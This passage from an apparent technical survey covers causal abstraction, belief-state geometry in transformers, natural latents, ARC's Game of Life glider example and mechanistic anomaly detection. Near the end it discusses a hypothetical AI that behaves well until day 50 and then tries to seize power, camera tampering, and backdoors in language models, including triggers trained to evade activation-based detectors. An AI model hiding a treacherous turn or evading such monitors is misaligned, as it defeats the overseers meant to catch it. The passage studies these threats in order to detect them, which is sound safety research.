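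The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end.

The theorem does not cover the random models, because they do not solve the task. They can still match the causal model because the map is part of the computation during an exchange. Without an exchange, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the models answer as poorly as before. A good score on interventions therefore means little unless the network also solves the task without them.

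Some algorithms were harder to match. For the four objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried a causal model that only copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. No map did much better than 50%. When they trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it reached 99% on those examples, so the map was probably too small to fit the complicated function in the proof for all inputs.

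### Restrictions, new names and unusual activations

Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations or other linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, as in the small transformers whose belief states researchers have read with linear maps. Otherwise, using only linear maps may miss what the network represents. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear maps can also mislead. When Geiger and colleagues tried rotations on random networks in 2023, the rotations achieved nothing in small networks, but their accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

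One can also test a map on unfamiliar cases. Sutter and colleagues call the construction in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete information about the activations and the network. When they used different names for training and testing, the learned maps had low accuracy on the new names, though the same maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on unfamiliar cases is probably the most practical remedy, but it depends on which cases are chosen.

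A third possibility is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had to do the same with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. They compared probes with others trained on arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured a probe's description length in bits. According to Sutter and colleagues, probing researchers never settled on a principled way to choose, and causal abstraction now has the same problem.

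*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the related problem that interventions can put a network into unusual states. In the example with two inputs, the exchange produces exactly the activations that the input (1, 1) produces. The exchange with the rival adding algorithm produces 6.4 and 8.6, which no input does. One could reject maps that lead to unusual activations, but this alone would not be enough, because the input (6, 0, 9) produces the activations 6 and 9, and the inverse map could return 6.0001 and 9 instead.

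### Whether a price on compute would help

Penalizing compute would only partly answer the objection. In causal abstraction, researchers choose a class of functions, such as rotations, and treat every function in it as equally acceptable. They test a correspondence by intervening, but they don't penalize the compute needed to explain why the interventions work. The 2021 algorithm allows any function but penalizes the compute used by both the function and its explanation. Its correspondences only read the network's variables. Since the observations have to be the same in both models, a random language model that gives the wrong names fails the test however much compute is allowed.

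For a network that solves its task, the algorithm still accepts many correspondences, but it ranks them. In the adding network without the trace, suppose each random digit or sum drawn and each addition counts as one unit of compute. Explaining the three inputs then takes 3 units. If the human model first adds x and y, explaining this sum takes 3 units, and explaining the output takes another 3 because the explanation can start from L₁. The total is 9. If the human model first adds y and z, the function has to compute that sum separately, which takes 3 units including its explanation. The explanation for the output then has to include all three digits and both of the network's additions, which takes 5 units, so the total is 11. The algorithm therefore ranks the first human model higher, and that model uses the same intermediate sum as the network.

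Penalizing the map's compute in an interchange intervention would help less. In a layer with 1,024 activations, a full rotation takes about a million multiplications. A more flexible reversible map with eight layers of width 64, the size that matched the random Pythia models, takes about as many if each layer twice passes 512 numbers through its 64 units and back. If only 64 of the rotated coordinates matter, computing them takes about 65,000 multiplications, about a sixteenth as many. The penalty would then favour the rotation wherever both maps work. But only the flexible map works on a random model, so the penalty would rule it out only if researchers also set a limit on compute.

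A penalty on operations alone also favours lookup tables, such as one that stores the right activations for each of the million pairs of inputs to the adding network. But explaining the table takes a lot of work, because one has to check its entries one by one. For the network with two inputs, showing that the rotation cancels the weights covers every exchange at once. The 2021 formula would not reflect this difference, because it counts the compute for a single sample, however many cases there are to check. To answer the objection, the penalty would have to include the work of showing that a match holds in all cases. It is hard to say how large this penalty would be for the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, since they leave open why these maps work on new sentences.

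## Hidden Markov models found in transformers' activations

A flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm, so a match that needs only a linear map is stronger evidence. Researchers have found such matches in transformers they trained only on sequences from a hidden Markov model. They wrote that model themselves, so they know it exactly.

### A hidden state and a belief about it

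A hidden Markov model is a process that is always in one of several states. At each step it outputs a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and outputs the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in determines the probabilities of the symbols. State 1 outputs A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

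The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees A. The three states output A with probabilities 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and since the states were equally likely, these three numbers are also the new belief. Next the observer sees B, which takes three steps to process:

1. The state may have changed before B appeared. State 1 now has probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two have 0.11375 each.
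2. Multiply each of these by the probability that the state outputs B. This gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009.
3. Divide by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The belief is now 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still quite probable because the process rarely changes state. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving from state i to state j and outputting x, the new belief is

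η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum from step 3.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. The next symbol does the same to the result, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself.

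### The triangle in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. It had four layers with one attention head each and could look at ten positions. At each position, the layers read from and add to a list of 64 numbers, the residual stream. After training, the researchers ran the network on all possible sequences and calculated the correct belief b for each. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that best predict b from the activations a in the last layer:

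minimise Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

The predicted beliefs showed the fractal in fine detail when plotted in the triangle. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the predicted probabilities were typically off by about 0.02.

A regression with 64 inputs might be able to produce a given shape from almost anything, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so that the target was still the fractal but no longer matched the inputs. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually as the network's predictions improved.

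The regression does not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A belief state is by definition what someone who knows the process would infer from the symbols. The network has received the same symbols and learned the same process, so translating its variables and simulating the observer give the same answer. The answers would differ if the observer were wrong about the process. For example, someone who thinks Mess3 moves to each other state with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05 would give state 2 a probability of 73% after seeing A and B, rather than the correct 59%. A regression onto that person's beliefs would test for the indirect correspondence.

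### Why a next-symbol predictor needs beliefs

Although the network is trained only to predict the next symbol, it needs a full belief about the hidden state, because two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after. Take a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle it starts. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the random bit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the 0 may be either the fixed one or the random bit, and the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that next symbol is 0, the one after it is certainly 0 in the first case and certainly 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would therefore make mistakes one step later.

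Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that outputs two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. The regression failed on the activations of each layer alone but worked on those of all layers together. In the resulting map, the distances between beliefs matched the true distances well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched the distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences between beliefs that it did not need to predict the next bit.

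Optimal prediction provably requires these distinctions in recurrent networks, which carry all their information about the past in one memory state. Transformers can look back at earlier positions, and Shai and colleagues only hypothesise that the claim holds for them. The theory also doesn't require the beliefs to be readable by a linear map. An earlier transformer, built by hand, solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so linearity is a finding about networks that gradient descent produces. The theory describes only an optimal predictor, and as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, it doesn't predict how a network generalises to sequences held out from training.

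### How attention approximates the update

The update rule processes symbols one after another, whereas an attention head processes all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a transformer with a single layer does instead. Its attention head starts from the belief of someone who has seen nothing, and each symbol adds a correction that ignores all the other symbols:

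P(state) + Σ [P(state | this symbol) − P(state)]

In Mess3, the evidence a symbol gives about the current state is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The theory therefore predicts that attention to a symbol n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, whatever the symbol is. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the trained networks. The vectors the attention head adds for A, B and C also point to the corners of a triangle, as predicted.

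With the numbers from the example above, the sum after A and B is 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14. This is not a probability distribution, and the correct belief is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The layer's second half, a small network that processes each position separately, has to correct the difference. After the attention step, the activations do form a fractal, but a different one from the fractal of beliefs, and the second half bends it into the right shape. (The formula matched the networks best when a state outputs its favoured symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range.)

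If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and a symbol's influence on the belief changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail to reproduce these sign changes, and it did fail. With two heads, the network learned to use one for even distances and the other for odd distances, and the two heads added vectors in opposite directions.

These results partly explain why the regression works, because the attention pattern is derived from the process and then confirmed in the weights. However, Piotrowski and colleagues describe only what the second half of the layer achieves, not how its weights achieve it.

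### Processes with several parts

A human model usually has many variables, and the correspondence needs a function for each. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a symbol had five parts. Each process has three hidden dimensions, so a belief about all five together has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in only 10 dimensions.

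The trained transformer used the compact form. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, although 120 were available. Beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions. A network with 480 dimensions also used the compact form.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer cannot tell which symbols are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When more of the symbols were random, the activations later expanded to recover the lost information. The early shrinking is encouraging for anyone looking for human variables one at a time, but a network may temporarily treat variables as independent when they are not.

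*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that influence each other, such as two agents who each react to what the other just did. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. In a game of "telephone" with up to five agents, the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially.

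The separation depends on what data the network receives. When Ehrlich and colleagues left one agent's actions out of the data, the ideal observer's belief no longer split into parts and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks used 27 on average instead of 16. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that one can describe any joint process of two variables as two agents in a feedback loop. A process may have several such descriptions, which also makes a correspondence harder to establish. The paper leaves open which one a transformer tends to represent, and it may not be the one a person would choose.

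### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Like any probe, the regression may read the belief from a direction that later layers ignore. If two directions contain the same information and the network uses only one, the regression can fit the other equally well. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had shown only that the network represents the beliefs, and had not tested for a circuit that updates them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests whether probes read unused directions in the same trained network, where the correct output is known for any inserted belief. According to its subtitle, unregularized probes favour "intervention-unfaithful features".

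Ehrlich and colleagues intervened on the activations by replacing the part that encodes the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's prediction and the correct one for the new combination. Replacing only part of the belief led to intermediate predictions, so the network had apparently learned how predictions depend on beliefs. However, the method did not steer predictions effectively for some of the other processes they tried.

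Results from language models are also mixed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences from hidden Markov models and replaced the belief in its activations. The model's predictions then usually matched the new belief better than the original one, and inserting random beliefs had no such effect. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), inserting a belief changed the model's recommendations, except in the upper layers, where researchers could still read the belief. A regression's fit is therefore a poor guide to where a belief has an effect.

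Ordinary text has no known hidden Markov model, so there are no correct beliefs to use as regression targets. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched for the shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B. He grouped the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer, looked for groups whose activations formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, and identified 13 good candidates. If such a shape represents a belief, a position inside it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

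Only one of the five also responded well to steering. Its corners seem to represent text in the first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, against at most 0.36 for the random groups, but the model that graded the results could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls his findings preliminary.

### Natural latents and the coin

The experiments find a correspondence in particular networks. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem instead concerns every possible model that makes the same predictions. As explained earlier, a natural latent meets two conditions for two observables X₁ and X₂. Written out for a latent variable Λ, they are:

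- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

For the core of the proof, suppose the network's latent variable satisfies mediation and the person's satisfies redundancy. Given a value of the network's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Each value of the network's variable therefore fixes the value of the person's.

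Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority, except when the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

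The approximate theorem adds up such errors. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, the network's variable determines the person's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Here this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the majority, so the bound is rather loose. But it holds for any other latent variable that makes the batches independent. An agent can work out the majority almost perfectly whether it thinks in terms of the coin's bias, thinks in terms of how the coin's metal is distributed, or remembers all the flips in the second batch.

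The majority is not a natural latent because it fails mediation. Even if Carol knows that heads won, 900 heads in the first batch would lead her to expect more heads in the second than 510 would. The bias is a better candidate, but no number of flips reveals its exact value. If we round it to one of ten equal intervals, the rounded bias contains 3.3 bits, and either batch leaves only about 0.3 of them uncertain. Rounding weakens mediation slightly, because the batches still share some information about where in the interval the bias lies.

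If two agents both use natural latents for the same observables, each agent's variable determines the other's. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the observables independent, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that different minds might arrive at it if they have limited room for intermediate results. This suggestion is an intuition and not part of the theorem.

### Where the guarantee stops

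Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each observable alone and the observables share no other information. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, but combining them often avoids this, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

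The guarantee does not apply to Mess3, where neither the hidden state nor the belief state is a natural latent over the symbols so far (X₁) and the symbols to come (X₂). Given either state, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but neither state is redundant. X₁ leaves the hidden state uncertain, and although X₁ determines the belief state exactly, X₂ does not.

The belief appears in the network instead because a transformer computes its activations from the past alone. If these activations contain everything that helps predict the future, they determine the probabilities of all future sequences, and in Mess3 those probabilities determine the belief. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also allows for models that aren't restricted to the past. One such model could use the true hidden state as its latent variable, and that state doesn't determine what an observer would have believed.

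Natural latents occur in processes where something persists. Wentworth and Lorell describe chains in which one part of the state almost never changes and the rest is soon forgotten. An observer can then infer the lasting part from either an early or a late stretch, and the two stretches are nearly independent given that part. If several authors each have a recognisable style, which of them wrote a long document could be such a variable. Shai and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model has to infer both who the user is and the user's current state. The theorem's guarantee would cover the user's identity but not their current state.

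### The compute that both approaches leave out

Neither the regression nor the theorem accounts for compute. In the Mess3 network, reading the three probabilities from 64 activations takes 192 multiplications. Calculating the belief directly from ten symbols takes 9 multiplications per symbol and 3 divisions at the end, or 93 operations. A penalty on the compute of this function alone would therefore favour ignoring the network and calculating the belief with the human model. This is harmless as long as the human model is right, since both methods give the same belief.

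For the five parallel processes, whether reading the network takes less compute than doing the inference directly depends on how the person does the inference. Reading 10 numbers from 120 activations takes 1,200 multiplications. Someone who knows that the processes are independent can update five small beliefs over eight symbols with 360 multiplications. Someone who does not know this has to update a belief about 243 joint states, which takes about 470,000, far more than reading the network.

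The penalty should also include an explanation of why the values follow the human probabilities. For Mess3, one can check all 59,049 sequences of ten symbols, which shows how well the map fits but not why it fits. With 432 symbols and eight positions, there are more than 10²¹ sequences, too many to check, so an explanation would have to start from the weights, as Piotrowski and colleagues' account of attention does.

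The theorem doesn't limit how much compute the translation can take. Suppose two newspapers print the same 600-digit number, which is the product of two large primes. The person's latent variable is the pair of primes, and the network's is the number. The primes are a natural latent, because each newspaper determines them and they account for everything the two newspapers have in common. The theorem therefore guarantees that the primes are a function of the network's variable, but computing that function requires factoring the number.

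## Gliders in the Game of Life: finding a concept through the reason for a correlation

The researchers who found belief states in transformers knew which variables to look for. Developers who want to find the concept of a cat inside a network have no complete list of human concepts and their probabilities. They may know only that certain observations tend to occur together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed using such correlations to locate concepts, and illustrated the idea with Conway's Game of Life.

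### Cells and gliders

The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, and all cells change at the same time by two rules:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies.

The rules do not mention objects, but some patterns move. The best known is the glider, which has five live cells. After four steps the same pattern reappears one cell further down and to the right (# marks a live cell):

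```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Many other patterns also move across the grid. *Searching for Spaceships* (Eppstein, 2000) describes a search program that found one that moves two cells every seven steps. People who watch the grid soon think in terms of objects that travel and collide. A network that computes every cell can predict these movements and collisions without a variable for a glider.

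The 2021 notes *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* begin with a human model of a Game of Life world. The network tracks every cell, while people see a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel gives the number of live cells in a block of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells. A new picture arrives every 10⁸ steps, long enough for a glider to cross two and a half blocks. People explain the pictures with still life (patterns that do not change), soup (patterns that keep changing, seemingly at random) and gliders. They also have rough rules, such as that soup sometimes emits gliders and turns any still life it touches into more soup.

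The indirect correspondence gives wrong answers about soup that regulates its own cell count, because people mistake it for still life. In the notes, people build thick walls of still life to protect a glider that must not be disturbed. An adversary could turn part of a wall into self-regulating soup and get through, while the wall still looked intact in the pictures.

The attempt stalled on how to train the intended translation from cells to human categories. Besides the empty-grid map described earlier, the consistency condition allows a translation that encodes the whole grid as a computer inside the human model, with calculations that match the real cells as they change. The human model was also wrong in places. It had no glider guns, patterns that repeatedly emit gliders, so people would consider a billion gliders from one patch of soup practically impossible. Requiring agreement with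 their probabilities would then penalize the correct translation.

### Two sensors on a diagonal

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, December 2022) describes an approach that requires much less human input. In its thought experiment, scientists do not know the rules and observe only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A sensor at each cell fires when the cell is alive.

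In a million steps, sensors A and B each fire 1,000 times. If they were independent, we would expect B to fire exactly 100 steps after A only about once. The scientists observe this 100 times. They suspect that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five cells.

The scientists then train a network to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the network fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of A and B. Its readings contain the same surplus of A-B patterns, and the scientists look for an explanation in the network's computation.

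The simplest heuristic explanation treats all cells as independent. The probability that a cell is alive after one step is then

56 · 0.1³ · 0.9⁵ + 0.1 · 28 · 0.1² · 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.048

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, which can be arranged in 56 ways, and the second covers live cells with exactly two, which can be arranged in 28. The calculation is correct for the first step. After that, neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, and repeating the calculation predicts that life dies out far too fast. More importantly, the calculation treats A and B as independent, so it doesn't explain the surplus.

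The cells start out independent and affect only their neighbours. An explanation of the surplus therefore has to mention patterns of cells that can affect both sensors. ARC's explanation has three parts:

1. The starting grid sometimes contains a glider in the right place. Five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider moving down and to the right can have any of the four forms shown above. This gives 0.004%, if we ignore the cells around it that must be dead.
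2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. If they are, applying the rules shows that the glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later, because it needs four steps for each of the 25 cells.

This predicts about 40 A-B patterns in a million steps, which is well short of 100 but far more than one. The estimate omits gliders that form later, and it understates how often debris blocks the way. ARC left both errors in to keep the example simple.

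The scientists can now check a new A-B pattern by looking at the cells in the network. If a glider was there at the start and nothing got in its way, they attribute the pattern to the glider, and otherwise to coincidence or another cause. In this small example, they could read the explanation and work out what a glider is. ARC wants to automate the check because people may be unable to follow the explanation in a network with trillions of parameters.

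The 2021 algorithm needed every human variable and its probabilities given its parents, but here people supply only one correlation and a set of training cases in which that correlation nearly always has its usual cause. They don't have to describe the concept, because the explanation identifies the variables that matter. The explanation also takes little compute. If we recompute 25 cells at each step, following a glider for 100 steps takes about 2,500 cell updates, while running even a 100 by 100 grid for 100 steps takes a million.

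### Gliders, acorns and special cases

A fuller explanation would include several causes of an A-B pattern. ARC gives illustrative probabilities of 0.004% for a glider, 0.0001% for a coincidence, and 0.000001% for an acorn, a small pattern that grows for a long time and might set off both sensors. If the scientists accepted any of these causes, they would mistake coincidences and acorns for gliders.

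Coincidences are easy to exclude because they add nothing to the correlation. Gliders account for 99.975% of the rest and acorns for 0.025%. One could search for the simplest explanation that accounts for most of the correlation and hope that it omits acorns. This is closest to Christiano's 2021 idea of choosing whatever is easiest to explain. ARC thought that idea worked better than other ways of penalising a reporter, but not in every case.

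ARC therefore preferred a more cautious test. The scientists require an explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the correlation in training. If any explanation that meets this requirement fails to cover the new case, they treat the case as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns meets the requirement, so they will always flag an acorn.

For any case, however, someone can construct an explanation that omits it. Suppose that ten particular cells were alive at the start of the new case, which happens once in ten billion grids. One could split the glider explanation in two, for grids with those ten cells alive and for all others, and keep only the second part. That part still explains almost all of the correlation but does not cover the new case. The same split works for any glider, so the scientists would have to flag every one. ARC hoped to avoid this by starting from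 a single explanation and allowing only parts of it to be dropped. An explanation that never mentions the ten cells has no separate part for them. Alternatively, a case could count as covered whenever the reasoning would work without the added assumption that excludes it.

Glider guns cause a different problem because the explanation includes how gliders form in a random starting grid. A glider from a gun therefore counts as abnormal, even though it travels from A to B in the usual way. ARC acknowledged that the scientists would then have an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted.

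### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A week earlier, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) had set out the general method. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that lead to a familiar output for an unusual reason, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Such an input may look ordinary, and an unusual input may still be processed normally.

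In the simplest version, a pattern of observations can occur for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The developers do not know which reasons are bad, but believe that bad ones account for at most a fraction ε of the cases in training. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

Σ_{k in S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ_k p_k

where the second sum includes all N reasons. The developers flag a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

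We can apply this to the cat and the camera with some invented numbers. Suppose a scale under the cat's cushion usually shows four kilograms when the camera shows a cat on the cushion, and that this happens in 2,000 training recordings. The cat came in through the door in 1,500 of them, through the window in 498 and down the chimney in one. In the remaining one, someone hacked the camera and put a weight on the scale. With ε at 0.1%, a plausibly good set must explain at least 1,998 recordings, so it has to include the door and the window but doesn't have to include the chimney or the hack.

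If the cat comes in through the window in a new recording, every plausibly good set explains it and the developers accept it. If someone hacks the camera and puts a weight on the scale, the set with only the door and the window does not explain the recording, so the developers flag it. Unlike the indirect correspondence, this test can separate two recordings that look the same. But it also flags a real cat that comes down the chimney. In the vault, it might flag a clever new defence of the diamond just as it flags tampering.

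ARC proposed to reduce such false alarms by looking for the latest common cause of the two observations. An explanation now has to meet three conditions:

- It accounts for nearly all of the correlation between picture and scale in training.
- It accounts for the picture in the new recording.
- It accounts for the reading on the scale in the new recording.

The developers flag the recording if some explanation meets all three conditions but doesn't account for the picture and the scale agreeing in that recording. When the cat comes down the chimney, the picture and the scale reading both depend on a cat being in the room. Any explanation of the training correlation must already include the step from a cat in the room to their agreement, so the recording passes. When the camera is hacked, an explanation can include that the hacker changed the picture and the scale but omit that these changes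 make them agree. That explanation still accounts for the training recordings, so the developers flag this recording.

Christiano was not sure that this would work. It is unclear what a correlation within a single case means, and ARC thought it could define this only for some simple kinds of explanation. The method also assumes that developers can find the explanation, which ARC thought would be quite difficult and had a good chance of being impossible.

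### Whether the result is the human concept

The method defines a concept partly by how its instances usually arise. ARC applies it to strawberries, whose shape, colour, seeds and flavour normally occur together because strawberries share a common ancestry. An atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry would look and taste the same, but its properties would occur together because a machine copied them, so the method would not count it as a strawberry. The method would also exclude a berry from a plant grown with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome, and it would not count a cat grown from a synthesised genome as a cat.

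Christiano first thought this was a flaw but later decided it was right. He compared it to transport: someone who asks an AI for it does not want the AI to kill the passenger and build a perfect copy at the destination. That is a good reason to be cautious about copies of people, but many people would call the berry a strawberry. The method may therefore find a concept that matches the human one in every training case but differs in new ones.

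The same boundary is hard to draw for an AI system's behaviour. When Daniel Filan interviewed ARC researcher Mark Xu in 2023, they discussed a system that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to seize power. Training ends on day 40, so the system's check for day 50 always comes out negative during training, and any explanation of its good behaviour has to rely on this. On day 50 the explanation no longer holds, so developers could flag the system before they see what it does. But they might flag a harmless system for the same reason if it first encounters the year 2024 after training.

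Xu thought the problem was easier when new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. With a million clean examples, developers can flag every mechanism they have not seen before and still expect a false alarm only about once in a million cases. Filan objected that, for new kinds of situation, a description of the system's reasoning may have to be very general to cover, say, learning an unfamiliar board game. A description that general might also cover a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

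Progress on the theory has since slowed. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. He could not describe how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plans, mostly set aside while ARC works on explaining why networks perform well.

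A precise definition is possible when the variables are already known. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) starts from a causal graph of observed quantities and treats both faulty measurements and changed relationships between quantities as interventions on the graph. A hacked camera would be a measurement anomaly here. Winer's problem is harder because it includes identifying the variables inside a network, which nobody has labelled.

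### Experiments on anomaly detection

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) nevertheless tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to identify when a model used the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

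On five arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored between 0.98 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. Scores on other tasks varied widely. For questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 on Mistral 7B but only 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned the faulty rule. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. In an earlier version of the data, each group had only one name, and detectors could do well using the name alone. Using 16 names per group made detection harder on most tasks.

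Most of these detectors measure how unusual the activations are, without explaining any correlation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the project, found that detectors designed to track mechanisms did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

The most successful recent method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), uses a network's errors instead of its activations. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the error on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the errors on them should rise and fall together. The anomaly score of a new input depends on how weakly the errors on it correlate with those on a set of trusted inputs.

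Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. ARC had recommended backdoors as a first test because researchers know when the abnormal mechanism is active. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues use a rating that combines how many attacks a defence stops with how much it reduces accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, against 0.83 for the next best. They chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, which developers could not do without examples of the attack. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

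In language models, the largest advantage was for triggers that activation-based detectors find hard to notice. The scores below have the same scale as those of Johnston and colleagues:

| Backdoor in Gemma 2-2B | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
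| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Keenan and colleagues note that their method takes more compute than activation-based detectors, which usually run the network only once per input. It also needs trusted inputs that the network handles by normal mechanisms, which correct outputs alone do not guarantee. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of trusted inputs containing the trigger rose to 5%.

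These results show that detectors can separate some mechanisms without a full explanation, but a backdoor differs from a hacked camera because training adds the backdoor to the weights as a separate behaviour. A network that simulates the Game of Life can use the same few weights for every cell, so changing them would probably affect gliders and acorns alike. ARC's explanation distinguishes gliders from acorns by which cells are alive. Similarly, a network that simulates a room in physical detail may use the same weights whether or not someone has hacked the camera.

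## A Boolean circuit: a heuristic explanation scored in bits

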